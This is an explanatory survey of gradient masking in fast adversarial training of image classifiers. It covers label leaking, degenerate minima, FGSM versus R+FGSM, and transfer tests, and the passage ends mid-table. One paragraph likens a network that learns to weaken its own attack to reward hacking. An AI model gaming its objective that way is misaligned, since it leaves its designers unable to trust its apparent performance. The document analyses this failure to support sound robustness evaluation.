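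He, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this test on CIFAR-10 in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a small residual network on FGSM examples until its accuracy under PGD collapsed, then gave each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation from that label. A network that ignored the perturbation would match the random label 10% of the time. Theirs matched it about 40% of the time when they trained and attacked at ε = 8, and over 90% of the time at ε = 16, where the perturbation largely determined the prediction.

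He and colleagues also followed one test image as the perturbation grew, repeating the attack with each of the ten classes treated as the true label. Small steps fooled the network. As the step approached full size, the network switched to predicting whichever class they had used to compute the perturbation. The loss therefore rose and then fell, as Na and colleagues' account requires, because the network had learned to respond to the label used in the attack.

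In the network trained at ε = 8, much of this response depended on one of the 64 first-layer channels. The network scored 75.9% on clean images and 99.3% under FGSM. Removing that channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 86.3 points but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes such perturbations as containing a trigger for each class.

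The transfer results of Mądry and colleagues suggest the same thing. FGSM images made on one FGSM-trained network raised the accuracy of another, which had started from different random weights, from 87.4% on clean images to 90.7%. Accuracy also rose in all four pairings of standard and wide networks. A weak perturbation might leave another network's accuracy unchanged, but there is no obvious reason for it to help. The same images lowered the accuracy of standard-width networks trained in other ways, from 79.4% to 78.1% with PGD training and from 92.7% to 74.0% with ordinary training. Networks trained on FGSM therefore seem to learn similar label patterns independently.

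This evidence favours label reading for FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10. The evidence for ImageNet is less direct because Kurakin and colleagues did not report a random-label test, but the size of the gain there is hard to explain unless the network was using the label.

### Which attack to use in training

The table shows the comparison that led Kurakin and colleagues to choose Step-LL. It gives accuracy after 90,000 updates, on clean images and on FGSM images at ε = 8. The FGSM test used the true label in every row, including rows where training did not use it.

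| Perturbation used in training | True label in training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM | Yes | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | No | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Step towards higher uncertainty | No | 76.4% | 59.5% |
| Step towards a random class | No | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Step-LL | No | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random noise of ±ε | No | 76.5% | 35.0% |

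FGSM training had the lowest clean accuracy as well as an inflated score under attack. Label leaking may also have raised the scores of the two methods that Kurakin and colleagues recommended, Step-LL and a step towards a random class. An FGSM perturbation at ε = 8 hardly changed the accuracy of the networks trained with these methods, and Na and colleagues found that a network trained with Step-LL can leak labels under FGSM.

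The predicted-class result is puzzling. This attack is identical to FGSM whenever the network's prediction is correct, so the network should learn much of the same pattern from it, yet the score is 44 points lower. A general failure of the method cannot explain the gap, because Tramèr and colleagues used the same attack for training on MNIST, and one of their networks then had an error rate of only 2.2% under FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

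"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" advises against testing with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. One remedy is to replace the true label with the network's top prediction. If that prediction is wrong, though, pushing the image away from it may correct the error. Counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack avoids this problem.

They also suggest choosing the perturbation that most changes the network's full set of class probabilities, measured by cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is lowest at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero, and the attack has to start from a slightly different point.

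Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, disagreed about which attack to train on and chose FGSM. They argued that training needs a strong attack. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FGSM did more damage than steps towards a random or least likely class, both to ordinary networks and to networks trained on each of the three attacks. They also used "label leaking" more loosely, to mean higher accuracy under large perturbations than under small ones. By that standard, even the ordinary ImageNet network showed label leaking, since its accuracy under Step-LL was slightly higher at ε = 16 than at ε = 8.

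Their experiments show that FGSM was the stronger attack on those datasets. They do not show which attack produces the most robust network when used for training, and the ranking may not hold on ImageNet, where Step-LL caused slightly more errors than FGSM on an ordinary Inception v3.

Vivek and colleagues saved copies of a network during training and used them to attack the finished version. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the most damaging copy reduced an FGSM-trained network to 56.09% accuracy, and early copies generally did the most harm. To counter this, they trained on FGSM examples from both the current network and its saved earlier versions, which raised the lowest accuracy to 79.28%. This may work partly because an earlier version has different weights and so produces label patterns that the current network cannot influence. The figures come from FGSM attacks, so they do not show how well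 the method works against PGD.

A network's gradient can become misleading even when the attack used in training does not rely on the true label. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues used the predicted class instead, to avoid label leaking. They then measured the approximation ratio, which is the loss that FGSM reaches divided by the loss that a strong iterative attack reaches. Adversarial training lowered this ratio from 17% to 0% in one architecture and from 25% to 0% in another, so FGSM had become almost useless against these networks. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to a degenerate minimum, where training loss is low because the attack is weak.

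## How can training reward a model for spoiling its own gradient?

In FGSM training, a network's weights determine both the attacked image and how the network classifies it. A change to the weights can therefore lower the training loss either by making the network resist harmful perturbations or by changing the gradient so that FGSM produces harmless ones. Tramèr and colleagues based their explanation of gradient masking on this double role.

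### Two kinds of solution

FGSM training puts the result of one gradient step in place of the true inner maximum, so the min-max problem becomes

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of J(θ, x + δ_F, y), where δ_F = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for a sufficiently flexible family of models, this problem has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. One is a robust model, for which no perturbation in the budget causes a high loss:

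J(θ, x + δ_F, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

The other is a model for which harmful perturbations exist but FGSM fails to find them:

J(θ, x + δ_F, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)

They call this a degenerate global minimum. Cross-entropy loss cannot go below zero, so if a model's loss is close to zero on every FGSM image, no other model can have a noticeably lower loss, not even a robust one. A better optimiser might escape a local minimum, but it would not help here because there is no noticeably lower loss to find.

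To be a global minimum, a model must satisfy the inequality and also have a loss close to zero on FGSM images. Some ordinary MNIST networks already satisfied the inequality to some degree before adversarial training, because their approximation ratios were low.

An ordinary network that classifies every training image correctly and confidently could be turned into such a model. Adding ε times a random pattern of plus and minus signs to an image usually does little harm, because random noise mostly cancels out. Changing the network's output only in a tiny region around each image can make the signs of the gradient there match a random pattern chosen for that image. FGSM then adds harmless noise. The loss on clean images stays the same, so including them in training does not rule this solution out. Harmful perturbations that end outside the tiny regions still work.

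The sketch assumes a model whose gradient can change sharply near each image. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient everywhere, so the sketch doesn't apply to it. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues found that one fully connected network stayed close to linear after training and was less prone to gradient masking. Adversarial training lowered its approximation ratio from 49% to 16%, but not to 0%.

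For ImageNet, "global minimum" is an idealisation. ImageNet models make many errors even on their training images, so the adversarially trained Inception v3 probably had a training loss well above zero. In an early version of the paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the model had converged to a solution they considered closer to the degenerate minimum than to the robust one.

### A one-dimensional example

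Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attacker can change by any δ between −1 and 1. Model A's loss is 1 + 0.8δ. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss reaches its true maximum of 1.8.

Model B has the same loss as model A except within 0.1 of zero, where straight lines connect these points:

| δ | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.08 |

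At δ = 0 the loss is still 1, but the slope is now −2. FGSM therefore moves to δ = −1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 3 there, but the actual loss is 0.2. For comparison, model C is robust, with a loss of 0.2 everywhere.

| Model | Slope at zero | Clean loss | Loss after FGSM | Worst loss in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

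Going from A to B cuts the loss on the attacked image from 1.8 to 0.2 but leaves the worst-case loss unchanged. The attacked image now has a lower loss than the clean one. The gradient has also grown, so masking does not require a small gradient.

If training used only attacked images, B and C would have the same training loss, although only C is robust. With an equal mixture of clean and attacked losses, as in the 2014 MNIST experiment, the loss is 1.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. C now has a lower loss than B, but only because C is also better on the clean image. B still has a lower training loss than A.

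Model B's gradient points the wrong way only when δ is between −0.05 and 0.05, which is 5% of the range. FGSM also works against B if the budget is small. At ε = 0.05, one step goes to δ = −0.05 and raises the loss to 1.1, the maximum for that budget. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar shape in an adversarially trained MNIST network, whose loss rose sharply very close to the image but changed little over a full step. They linked this shape to Kurakin and colleagues' finding that FGSM sometimes succeeds more often with a smaller ε.

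Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the general problem for any attack. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as its average loss under the worst perturbations minus its average loss under the perturbations that the attack finds. Rearranging the definition gives

loss under the attack = worst-case loss − obscurity

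Model B's obscurity to FGSM is 1.6, while models A and C have none. Training can lower the loss under FGSM either by lowering the worst-case loss or by raising the obscurity. Because obscurity is never negative, the loss under an attack is never higher than the worst-case loss. A larger test set gives a better estimate of a model's ordinary loss, but attacking more images with FGSM only gives a better estimate of the loss under FGSM, which can still be below the worst case.

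Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent does well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend. Here the formal objective is a low loss on the images that FGSM produces, while the designer wants a low loss on every image within the budget. The comparison fits the result well but the training process less well, because the usual update does not account for how the weights affect the attack.

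### Is this just overfitting to one attack?

A simpler explanation would be that the network learns to withstand only the particular perturbations used in training. The training perturbations should then still fool networks that never trained on them. In a degenerate minimum, the perturbations themselves are weak, so other networks should also withstand them easily.

Tramèr and colleagues compared FGSM examples made on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using MNIST at ε = 0.3. Examples made on an ordinary network caused a 50.7% error rate on another ordinary network with a different architecture. Examples made on an adversarially trained version of the source network caused a 25.4% error rate. The team found the same pattern on ImageNet and, in an early version of the paper, rejected overfitting as the explanation.

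The fall from 50.7% to 25.4% is good evidence that the attack itself had become weaker, but it does not rule out overfitting altogether. The perturbations still fooled another network on a quarter of the digits, while the adversarially trained network misclassified only 3.6%, so it had probably also learned to resist its own perturbations in particular. The final version makes a weaker claim, that the degenerate minimum "can be more subtle than a simple case of overfitting".

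Some of the MNIST perturbations helped the network. Many perturbations traced the outline of the digit and only dimmed it. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced the digit entirely with the signed gradient, the adversarially trained network still classified 43% of the test set correctly.

Label leaking can produce a degenerate minimum. A network that infers the label from an FGSM perturbation has a low loss on FGSM images while PGD still finds harmful perturbations, so the inequality holds. A degenerate minimum can also occur without label leaking. In the construction with random patterns, the perturbation contains no information about the class.

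Later papers have often called the problem overfitting anyway. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the term to mean overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training images. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) tracked the ratio of the loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones while they trained a small MNIST network with FGSM. The ratio rose at first, then fell, and after about 2,000 updates it was below 1, as it is for model B. Under multi-step training it rose and levelled off.

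As the ratio began to fall, the network's loss on FGSM examples made on an ordinary network began to rise. Vivek and Babu interpret this as overfitting, by analogy with rising validation loss in ordinary training. The degenerate-minimum explanation predicts the same rise, because training only on weak perturbations doesn't push a network to stay resistant to strong ones made on another network. Their measurements can't distinguish the two explanations, but Vivek and Babu also conclude that the network learns to prevent FGSM from generating adversarial examples, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about what to call the failure.

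In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) use the term "degenerate minimum" more broadly. They argue that multi-step training also ends in one, because the loss is too flat around each image. Their evidence is an MNIST network trained with PGD under a maximum-norm budget and then attacked under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Its accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD but 0.0% under an attack that averages gradients over random nearby points.

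This shows that PGD badly overestimated the network's robustness under the Euclidean budget, but it is weak evidence of a degenerate minimum in the original sense, which concerns the budget used in training. Under that budget, accuracy was 91.3% against the new attack and 92.5% against PGD, so PGD missed little that the new attack could find. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. Flatness is also a poor explanation for the single-step ImageNet model, because Tramèr and colleagues found that its gradients were larger than an ordinary model's.

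### Does training lead there?

The argument shows that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. A robust solution would lower the training loss just as far.

Gradient descent cannot aim directly for a weaker attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write out the full derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights. In the notation used here, it is

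dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dδ_F/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂δ

The term ∂J/∂θ measures how the weights affect the loss when the perturbation stays fixed. The remaining term measures how the weights affect the loss by changing the perturbation. Only this second term could steer training towards a weaker attack, and for FGSM it is zero almost everywhere, because the perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient's components. A small enough change in the weights leaves those signs unchanged unless a component is exactly zero. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that FGSM training does not account for how the adversary will react to a change in the model's weights.

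In the one-dimensional example, suppose training could vary the slope of the short middle line in model B without changing the loss further out. The attacked loss is 1.8 for every positive slope and 0.2 for every negative one. Its derivative with respect to the slope is therefore zero in both ranges, so gradient descent would not change the slope, even though switching it from positive to negative would lower the loss by 1.6.

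Tramèr and colleagues write that the model "learns to generate weak perturbations", which describes the outcome but not the mechanism. In the early version of their paper, they explain that a network might stay in a degenerate minimum because, once its gradient produces easy examples, the adversarial part of the loss has little further influence on training. That explanation does not cover how the network reaches the minimum.

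Real weight updates have a finite size, so a step taken for some other reason can flip the signs of the input gradients. *ZeroGrad* (2021) suggests that the many tiny input gradients may be the cause, because their signs are fragile. FGSM changes those pixels by the full ε too, so a slight change in the weights can greatly alter the perturbation.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues propose a reason for the sharp curvature of the loss in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022). They added a simple, class-specific pattern to CIFAR-10 images and found that curvature rose early in training under both FGSM and PGD. PGD training later brought it under control, but FGSM training did not, and FGSM stopped working. They attribute the rise to the network combining the pattern with features of the original images, which it had to do to become robust.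 When they removed the overlap between the pattern and the images, curvature stayed low. On this account, curvature first rises as a by-product of learning to be robust, without any reward for weakening the attack.

Training could then make the problem worse even without a reaction term. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) found that the single-step attack lowered the loss on a few examples while the network was still robust. They argue that training on these examples distorts the network further, which produces more of them. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse of robustness but did not prevent it, so they seem to speed up the process rather than start it.

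Restoring the reaction term is one way to test its role. Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks with a useful derivative, such as small rotations of the input or a step proportional to the gradient, but training on them regularised the network much less. They thought these examples might simply be easier. Zhang and colleagues dropped the sign function and added the reaction term to the update. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their networks had 48.83% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 45.49% for single-step training with a random start.

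If the reaction term pushed strongly towards masking, restoring it should have made robustness worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the new method also used an extra gradient step to choose its starting point and took more than two and a half times as long per epoch. Zhang and colleagues also reported the most robust version of each network from the whole training run, which would hide a later collapse.

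Single-step training does not always lead to a degenerate minimum. In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues called it "surprising" that single-step training with a random start, a well-chosen step size and early stopping could give white-box robustness comparable to that from multi-step training.

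## What shows that the gradients were masked?

Iter-LL had already fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on nearly every image at ε = 16, so harmful perturbations existed. The model's resistance to single-step attacks could therefore have come from a misleading gradient or from overfitting to the training perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues looked for signs of a misleading gradient in v3adv, the model from Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. They also examined IRv2adv, which they trained with the same recipe on Inception ResNet v2, a more accurate architecture.

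No standard test for gradient masking existed then, so Tramèr and colleagues relied on several measurements, each of which must be compared with what a truly robust model would score. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still finds no unified procedure that covers all kinds of system.

### How far one step falls short

Tramèr and colleagues calculated the approximation ratio on ImageNet by dividing the loss after Step-LL by the loss that an iterative attack reached on 1,000 random test images. The highest possible loss within the budget may be greater, which would make the true ratios lower than those reported. Adversarial training reduced the ratio from 19% to 7% for Inception v3, and from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2.

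When Tramèr and colleagues write that Step-LL gets "within 19% of the optimum loss", they must mean that it reached 19% of the optimum, because they call the figure an approximation ratio and treat its fall to 7% as a deterioration. The phrase would normally mean that it reached at least 81%.

An attack can succeed even when the ratio is 19%, because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. If Step-LL cuts the probability of the true class to one in ten, the loss is about 2.3 and the model has probably changed its answer. If an iterative attack cuts that probability to one in a million, the loss is 13.8. The ratio is then only 17%, although both attacks succeed.

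A truly robust model should have a ratio close to 100%, since no perturbation raises its loss much further than a single step does. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio is 100% for the robust model C and 11% for the masked model B. It is also 100% for model A, which has a straight loss but is not robust, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that a model is robust. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked the losses during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. While the network was still robust, the average PGD loss never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, a ratio of at least 95%. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the gap between the two losses stayed small throughout PGD training but grew large during FGSM training.

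If adversarial training had made v3adv robust, its ratio should therefore have risen, but it fell. The fall does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that had only learned to withstand Step-LL perturbations would also have a lower loss under Step-LL and an unchanged loss under the iterative attack.

### The direction and size of the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues also compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average fell from 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 to 0.02 for v3adv. If both attacks move every pixel value by the full ε, a similarity of c means that they choose the same sign for a share (1 + c)/2 of the values. On that assumption, agreement fell from 56.5% to 51%, compared with 50% expected by chance. An Inception v3 image has 299 × 299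 × 3 = 268,203 values, so the similarity between two random patterns would typically differ from zero by only about 0.002. The single-step and multi-step perturbations on v3adv were therefore still related, but very weakly.

A well-behaved model should have a high similarity, because further steps only repeat the first one when the gradient is constant throughout the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues had no truly robust ImageNet model to compare with v3adv. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, where PGD training does produce robust networks. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18. The accuracies and the similarity are for ε = 8. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

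| Training | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Cosine similarity | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.068 |
| Step-LL, ε = 8 | 31.5% | 21.0% | 0.64 | 0.052 |
| Step-LL, ε = 16 | 57.0% | 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.239 |
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.742 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.020 |
| PGD, ε = 16 | 39.0% | 33.0% | 0.79 | 0.008 |

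The robust networks had similarities above 0.6, while v3adv had 0.02. These values are not directly comparable, because the datasets, architectures and budgets differ, and Gomes warns that each architecture needs its own robust benchmark. The ordinary network also had a low similarity, so a low value indicates masking only in a model that otherwise appears robust. Step-LL training at ε = 8 gave the network real robustness and a useful gradient, while the same method at ε = 16 gave almost none. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images, but the differences that matter here are much larger than the resulting uncertainty.

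A model's gradients can lead an attacker in a consistent direction even if the model isn't robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared networks trained with 20-step PGD at two budgets on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Successive gradients along the attack were about equally well aligned at both budgets, although the networks' robust accuracies differed substantially. Alignment measures can reveal misleading gradients, but they are poor at ranking models whose gradients are sound.

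The size of the gradient rules out masking by a flat loss. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, caused that kind of masking by making gradient computations numerically unstable, and such masking still happens by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks so confident in their answers that numerical rounding reduced their gradients to zero. In the early version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether adversarial training had a similar smoothing effect and found that it did not. The average gradient norm (the gradient's Euclidean length) rose from 0.10 for Inception v3 to 0.17 for v3adv.

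A robust model's gradient should have shrunk, as it did in Gomes's PGD-trained networks. The average gradient instead rose to 0.17, but the standard deviation across images was 0.23. Some images must have had gradients well below the average, so the loss may still have been flat around part of the test set.

A common check for masking would probably have missed the problem because v3adv's gradient was large. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, reports gradient norms and compares the change in loss over a tiny step with the change that the gradient predicts. The largest of these steps moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.01. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a full perturbation at ε = 16/256 moves an Inception v3 image by about 32, more than 3,000 times as far. The check can confirm that the gradient is correct at the image, but v3adv's gradient failed to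 predict the loss further away.

### The loss around an image

To see where the gradient went wrong, Tramèr and colleagues plotted v3adv's loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images. Each point of the slice has the form

x* = x + ε₁ · g + ε₂ · g⊥

where g is the sign pattern of v3adv's own gradient at the image x. The other direction, g⊥, is a sign pattern orthogonal to g, which they took from the gradient of another Inception model whose adversarial examples fooled v3adv. A robust model's loss would stay low over the whole slice. In the plots, v3adv's loss curves sharply close to the image, and its slope there is a poor guide to the loss over the rest of the slice.

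The early version includes similar plots for an MNIST network. Its loss barely changed over a full step along its own signed gradient, but rose enough along another network's signed gradient to cause a misclassification. The sharp rise close to the image was tiny. The scale of the close-up ends at about 0.0003, while the loss elsewhere in the slice reaches the order of 1. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so even a rise that small is enough to set the direction of the whole step.

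These plots illustrate masking but don't show how common it is, because Tramèr and colleagues chose images on which a transferred attack had succeeded. Gomes averaged the loss along the gradient direction over many CIFAR-10 images. In undefended networks the loss rose quickly and stayed high, and in robust ones it rose much less. In networks with masked gradients it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped rapidly.

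A different method also links robustness to a straighter loss. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output changes at a constant rate until the input crosses into the next piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, counted exactly how many pieces a straight line through an image crosses. Networks with robust training had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the image. This suggests that a robust model would not have the sharp bends found around v3adv's images, although piece counts do not measure how much the slope changes from one piece to the next.

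### Perturbations from other models

The transfer results are the clearest evidence that v3adv's apparent robustness was misleading. The table shows top-1 error rates on 10,000 random test images under Step-LL, with a budget of 16/256 of the pixel range (about 16 levels). Each row is a target model and each column is a source model. The attack is white-box when the source and target are the same.

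| Target | From Inception v4 | From Inception v3 | From v3adv | From Inception ResNet v2 | From IRv2adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% | 31.1% | 36.6% | 30.9% |
| Inception v3 | 43.8% | 69.6% | 36.4% | 42.1% | 35.1% |
| v3adv | 36.3% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 30.8% | 50.7% | 31.9% |
| IRv2adv | 31.0% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 21.4% |

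The white-box attack causes the most errors on all three ordinary models, as expected if it uses the weights well, but the fewest on v3adv. That model misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of images perturbed with its own gradient, and 36.3% of images perturbed with Inception v4's. Its own gradient added 4.6 points of error, and Inception v4's added 14.3. The sampling error on each figure is about half a point, so chance cannot explain the 9.7-point gap. The same comparison on MNIST in 2014 produced a gap of only 1.7 points.

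Adversarial training did give v3adv some protection. Examples from Inception v4 caused a 43.8% error rate on the ordinary Inception v3 and 36.3% on v3adv, an improvement of 7.5 points. But testing each model only on its own examples suggests an improvement of 43 points, from 69.6% to 26.6%. Kurakin and colleagues had assumed that a model that resists its own single-step perturbations would also resist those of other models, but v3adv had a higher error rate on the examples from Inception v4 than on its own.

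As on MNIST, perturbations computed on the adversarially trained models had also become less effective against other models, which overfitting alone would not explain. Examples from the ordinary Inception v3 caused error rates of 39.2% on Inception v4 and 38.0% on Inception ResNet v2, while examples from v3adv caused 31.1% and 30.8%. Examples from IRv2adv were weaker in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training had made the linear approximation used by the attack less accurate.

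Perturbations might also transfer poorly between models that rely on different features of an image, even if the gradients are sound. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because perturbations from the ordinary models still caused considerable error on v3adv. Examples from IRv2adv were relatively weak against ordinary models but caused a 35.9% error rate on v3adv, about as high as those from any other source. The paper does not discuss this puzzling result.

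Transferred attacks can reveal masking even when a model has no gradient. In the early version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on MNIST. It classified 97.1% of clean digits correctly, but FGSM examples from a neural network transferred to it at a rate of 99%. The team advised testing every defence against both white-box and transferred attacks.

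### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading region is small, a white-box attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, R+FGSM, which divides the budget between a random step of size α and a gradient step of size ε − α:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

The version for the least likely class, R+Step-LL, replaces the second line with

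x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, ℓ))

Both attacks need only one gradient, and neither can move a pixel by more than α + (ε − α) = ε. On ImageNet, α was half of ε, so each pixel value first moves 8 levels in a random direction and then 8 levels in the direction given by the gradient. The two moves cancel for about half of the values, leaving them unchanged, and add up to a change of 16 levels for the rest.

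When the loss is linear, the random step uses half the perturbation budget without raising the loss on average, and the gradient step is only half as long as in FGSM. The random step helps when the gradient at the image is misleading, as the models from the one-dimensional example show. The table gives the loss after each attack, averaged over both possible random steps.

| Attack | Model A (straight loss) | Model B (masked) | Model C (robust) |
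|---|---|---|---|
| One full gradient step | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Two gradient half-steps | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

For model B, the random half-step leads to δ = 0.5 or δ = −0.5. Both lie well outside the kink around zero, so the slope there is 0.8 and correctly points to the right. The gradient half-step then goes from 0.5 to 1, where the loss is 1.8, or from −0.5 back to 0, where it is 1. The average loss is 1.4. An attacker who takes two gradient half-steps instead first follows the false slope to −0.5 and then returns to the start, where the loss is 1.0. Starting with a random step therefore gives a higher loss on average than starting with a gradient step.

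The same happened with v3adv. The table compares top-1 error rates at ε = 16/256, again on 10,000 images. The two-step attack is Iter-LL with two gradient computations.

| Model | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| v3adv | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
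| IRv2adv | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

R+Step-LL raised v3adv's error rate to 64.8%, 38.2 points higher than Step-LL did, without computing any more gradients. It even did better than the two-step attack, which computes twice as many. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that v3adv's local gradients were "worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples". This conclusion holds only for v3adv. On IRv2adv, adding the random step raised the error rate by a still large 16.1 points, but the two-step attack raised it more.

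The random step also made the attack stronger on ordinary models, by between 5.6 and 10.4 points, so a small improvement is not evidence that adversarial training masked the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the loss is generally less smooth near the images. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a related irregularity in networks with ordinary training. In one of their comparisons, a line in the FGSM direction typically crossed 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of distance as one in a random direction.

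The attack improved because it computed the gradient at a different point, not because its gradient step was shorter. A shorter step could have helped, since Step-LL and FGSM sometimes do more harm with a smaller ε. But in the early version, FGSM with only the reduced budget ε − α and no random step was a weaker attack on every model than FGSM with the full budget.

With the random step, the white-box attack was again the most harmful one for every target. On v3adv, white-box R+Step-LL caused a 64.8% error rate, while the best transferred version caused 34.0%. An attacker who knew v3adv's weights could therefore exploit them by computing the gradient after the random step instead of at the original image. R+Step-LL is a poor choice for an attacker without the weights, because the random step makes perturbations transfer less well. Examples from Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate on v3adv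 with Step-LL and 31.4% with R+Step-LL. A likely reason is that half the perturbation budget goes into random noise, which does not help fool another model.

### Counting the harmful directions

A model can be vulnerable in one direction around an image or in many. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many by looking for orthogonal perturbations that each fooled the model. When perturbations change every pixel value by ±ε, two are orthogonal if they have the same sign on exactly half of the values.

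They built the candidates from the signed gradient. For four candidates, one can divide the pixel values at random into four equal groups. The first candidate follows the signed gradient except in the first group, where it reverses the signs. The second reverses them in the second group, and so on. Any two candidates agree on two of the four groups, so they are orthogonal. Each follows the gradient on 75% of the values and goes against it on 25%, so if the loss is linear, each increases it by half as much as FGSM on average.

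For larger numbers of candidates, the groups follow the rows of a regular Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus ones whose rows are orthogonal and have the same sum. Each of k candidates achieves on average 1/√k of FGSM's increase. Tramèr and colleagues proved that k orthogonal patterns cannot all match the signed gradient more closely than this. At k = 100, their upper limit, each candidate matches the signed gradient on only 55% of the values.

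The search covered 500 correctly classified images for each model, at ε = 4, 10 and 16. For the ordinary Inception v3, it found more than 50 harmful directions for around 30% of the images. The results for v3adv fell into two groups when ε was 10 or more. The search found no harmful directions aligned with the gradient for roughly 80% of the images, and 90 or more for most of the others.

Iter-LL left v3adv with only 1.5% accuracy at ε = 16, so harmful perturbations must have existed around nearly all of the 80% of images where the search found no harmful directions. The search missed them because it started from the gradient. The 80% could be mistaken for success, since a robust model would also have no harmful directions around most images. On the images with 90 or more harmful directions, the gradient still worked. The model was extremely fragile there, because a perturbation that followed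 the gradient on little more than half of the values was enough to fool it. Tramèr and colleagues call the split "curious" and do not explain why training would mask the gradient on some images and not on others.

### The same tests on MNIST

To see whether the effect was specific to ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the main tests on MNIST with four architectures. A, B and C are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and D is fully connected. They trained each one with FGSM at ε = 0.3 for 12 passes through the data. Only B used input dropout, which randomly blanks out a fifth of the pixels during training, so they also trained a version of B without it. The table gives error rates for the adversarially trained networks, and the last column shows the error rate under the most harmful FGSM attack transferred from ordinary networks.

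| Architecture | Approximation ratio, before → after | FGSM | R+FGSM | Worst transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
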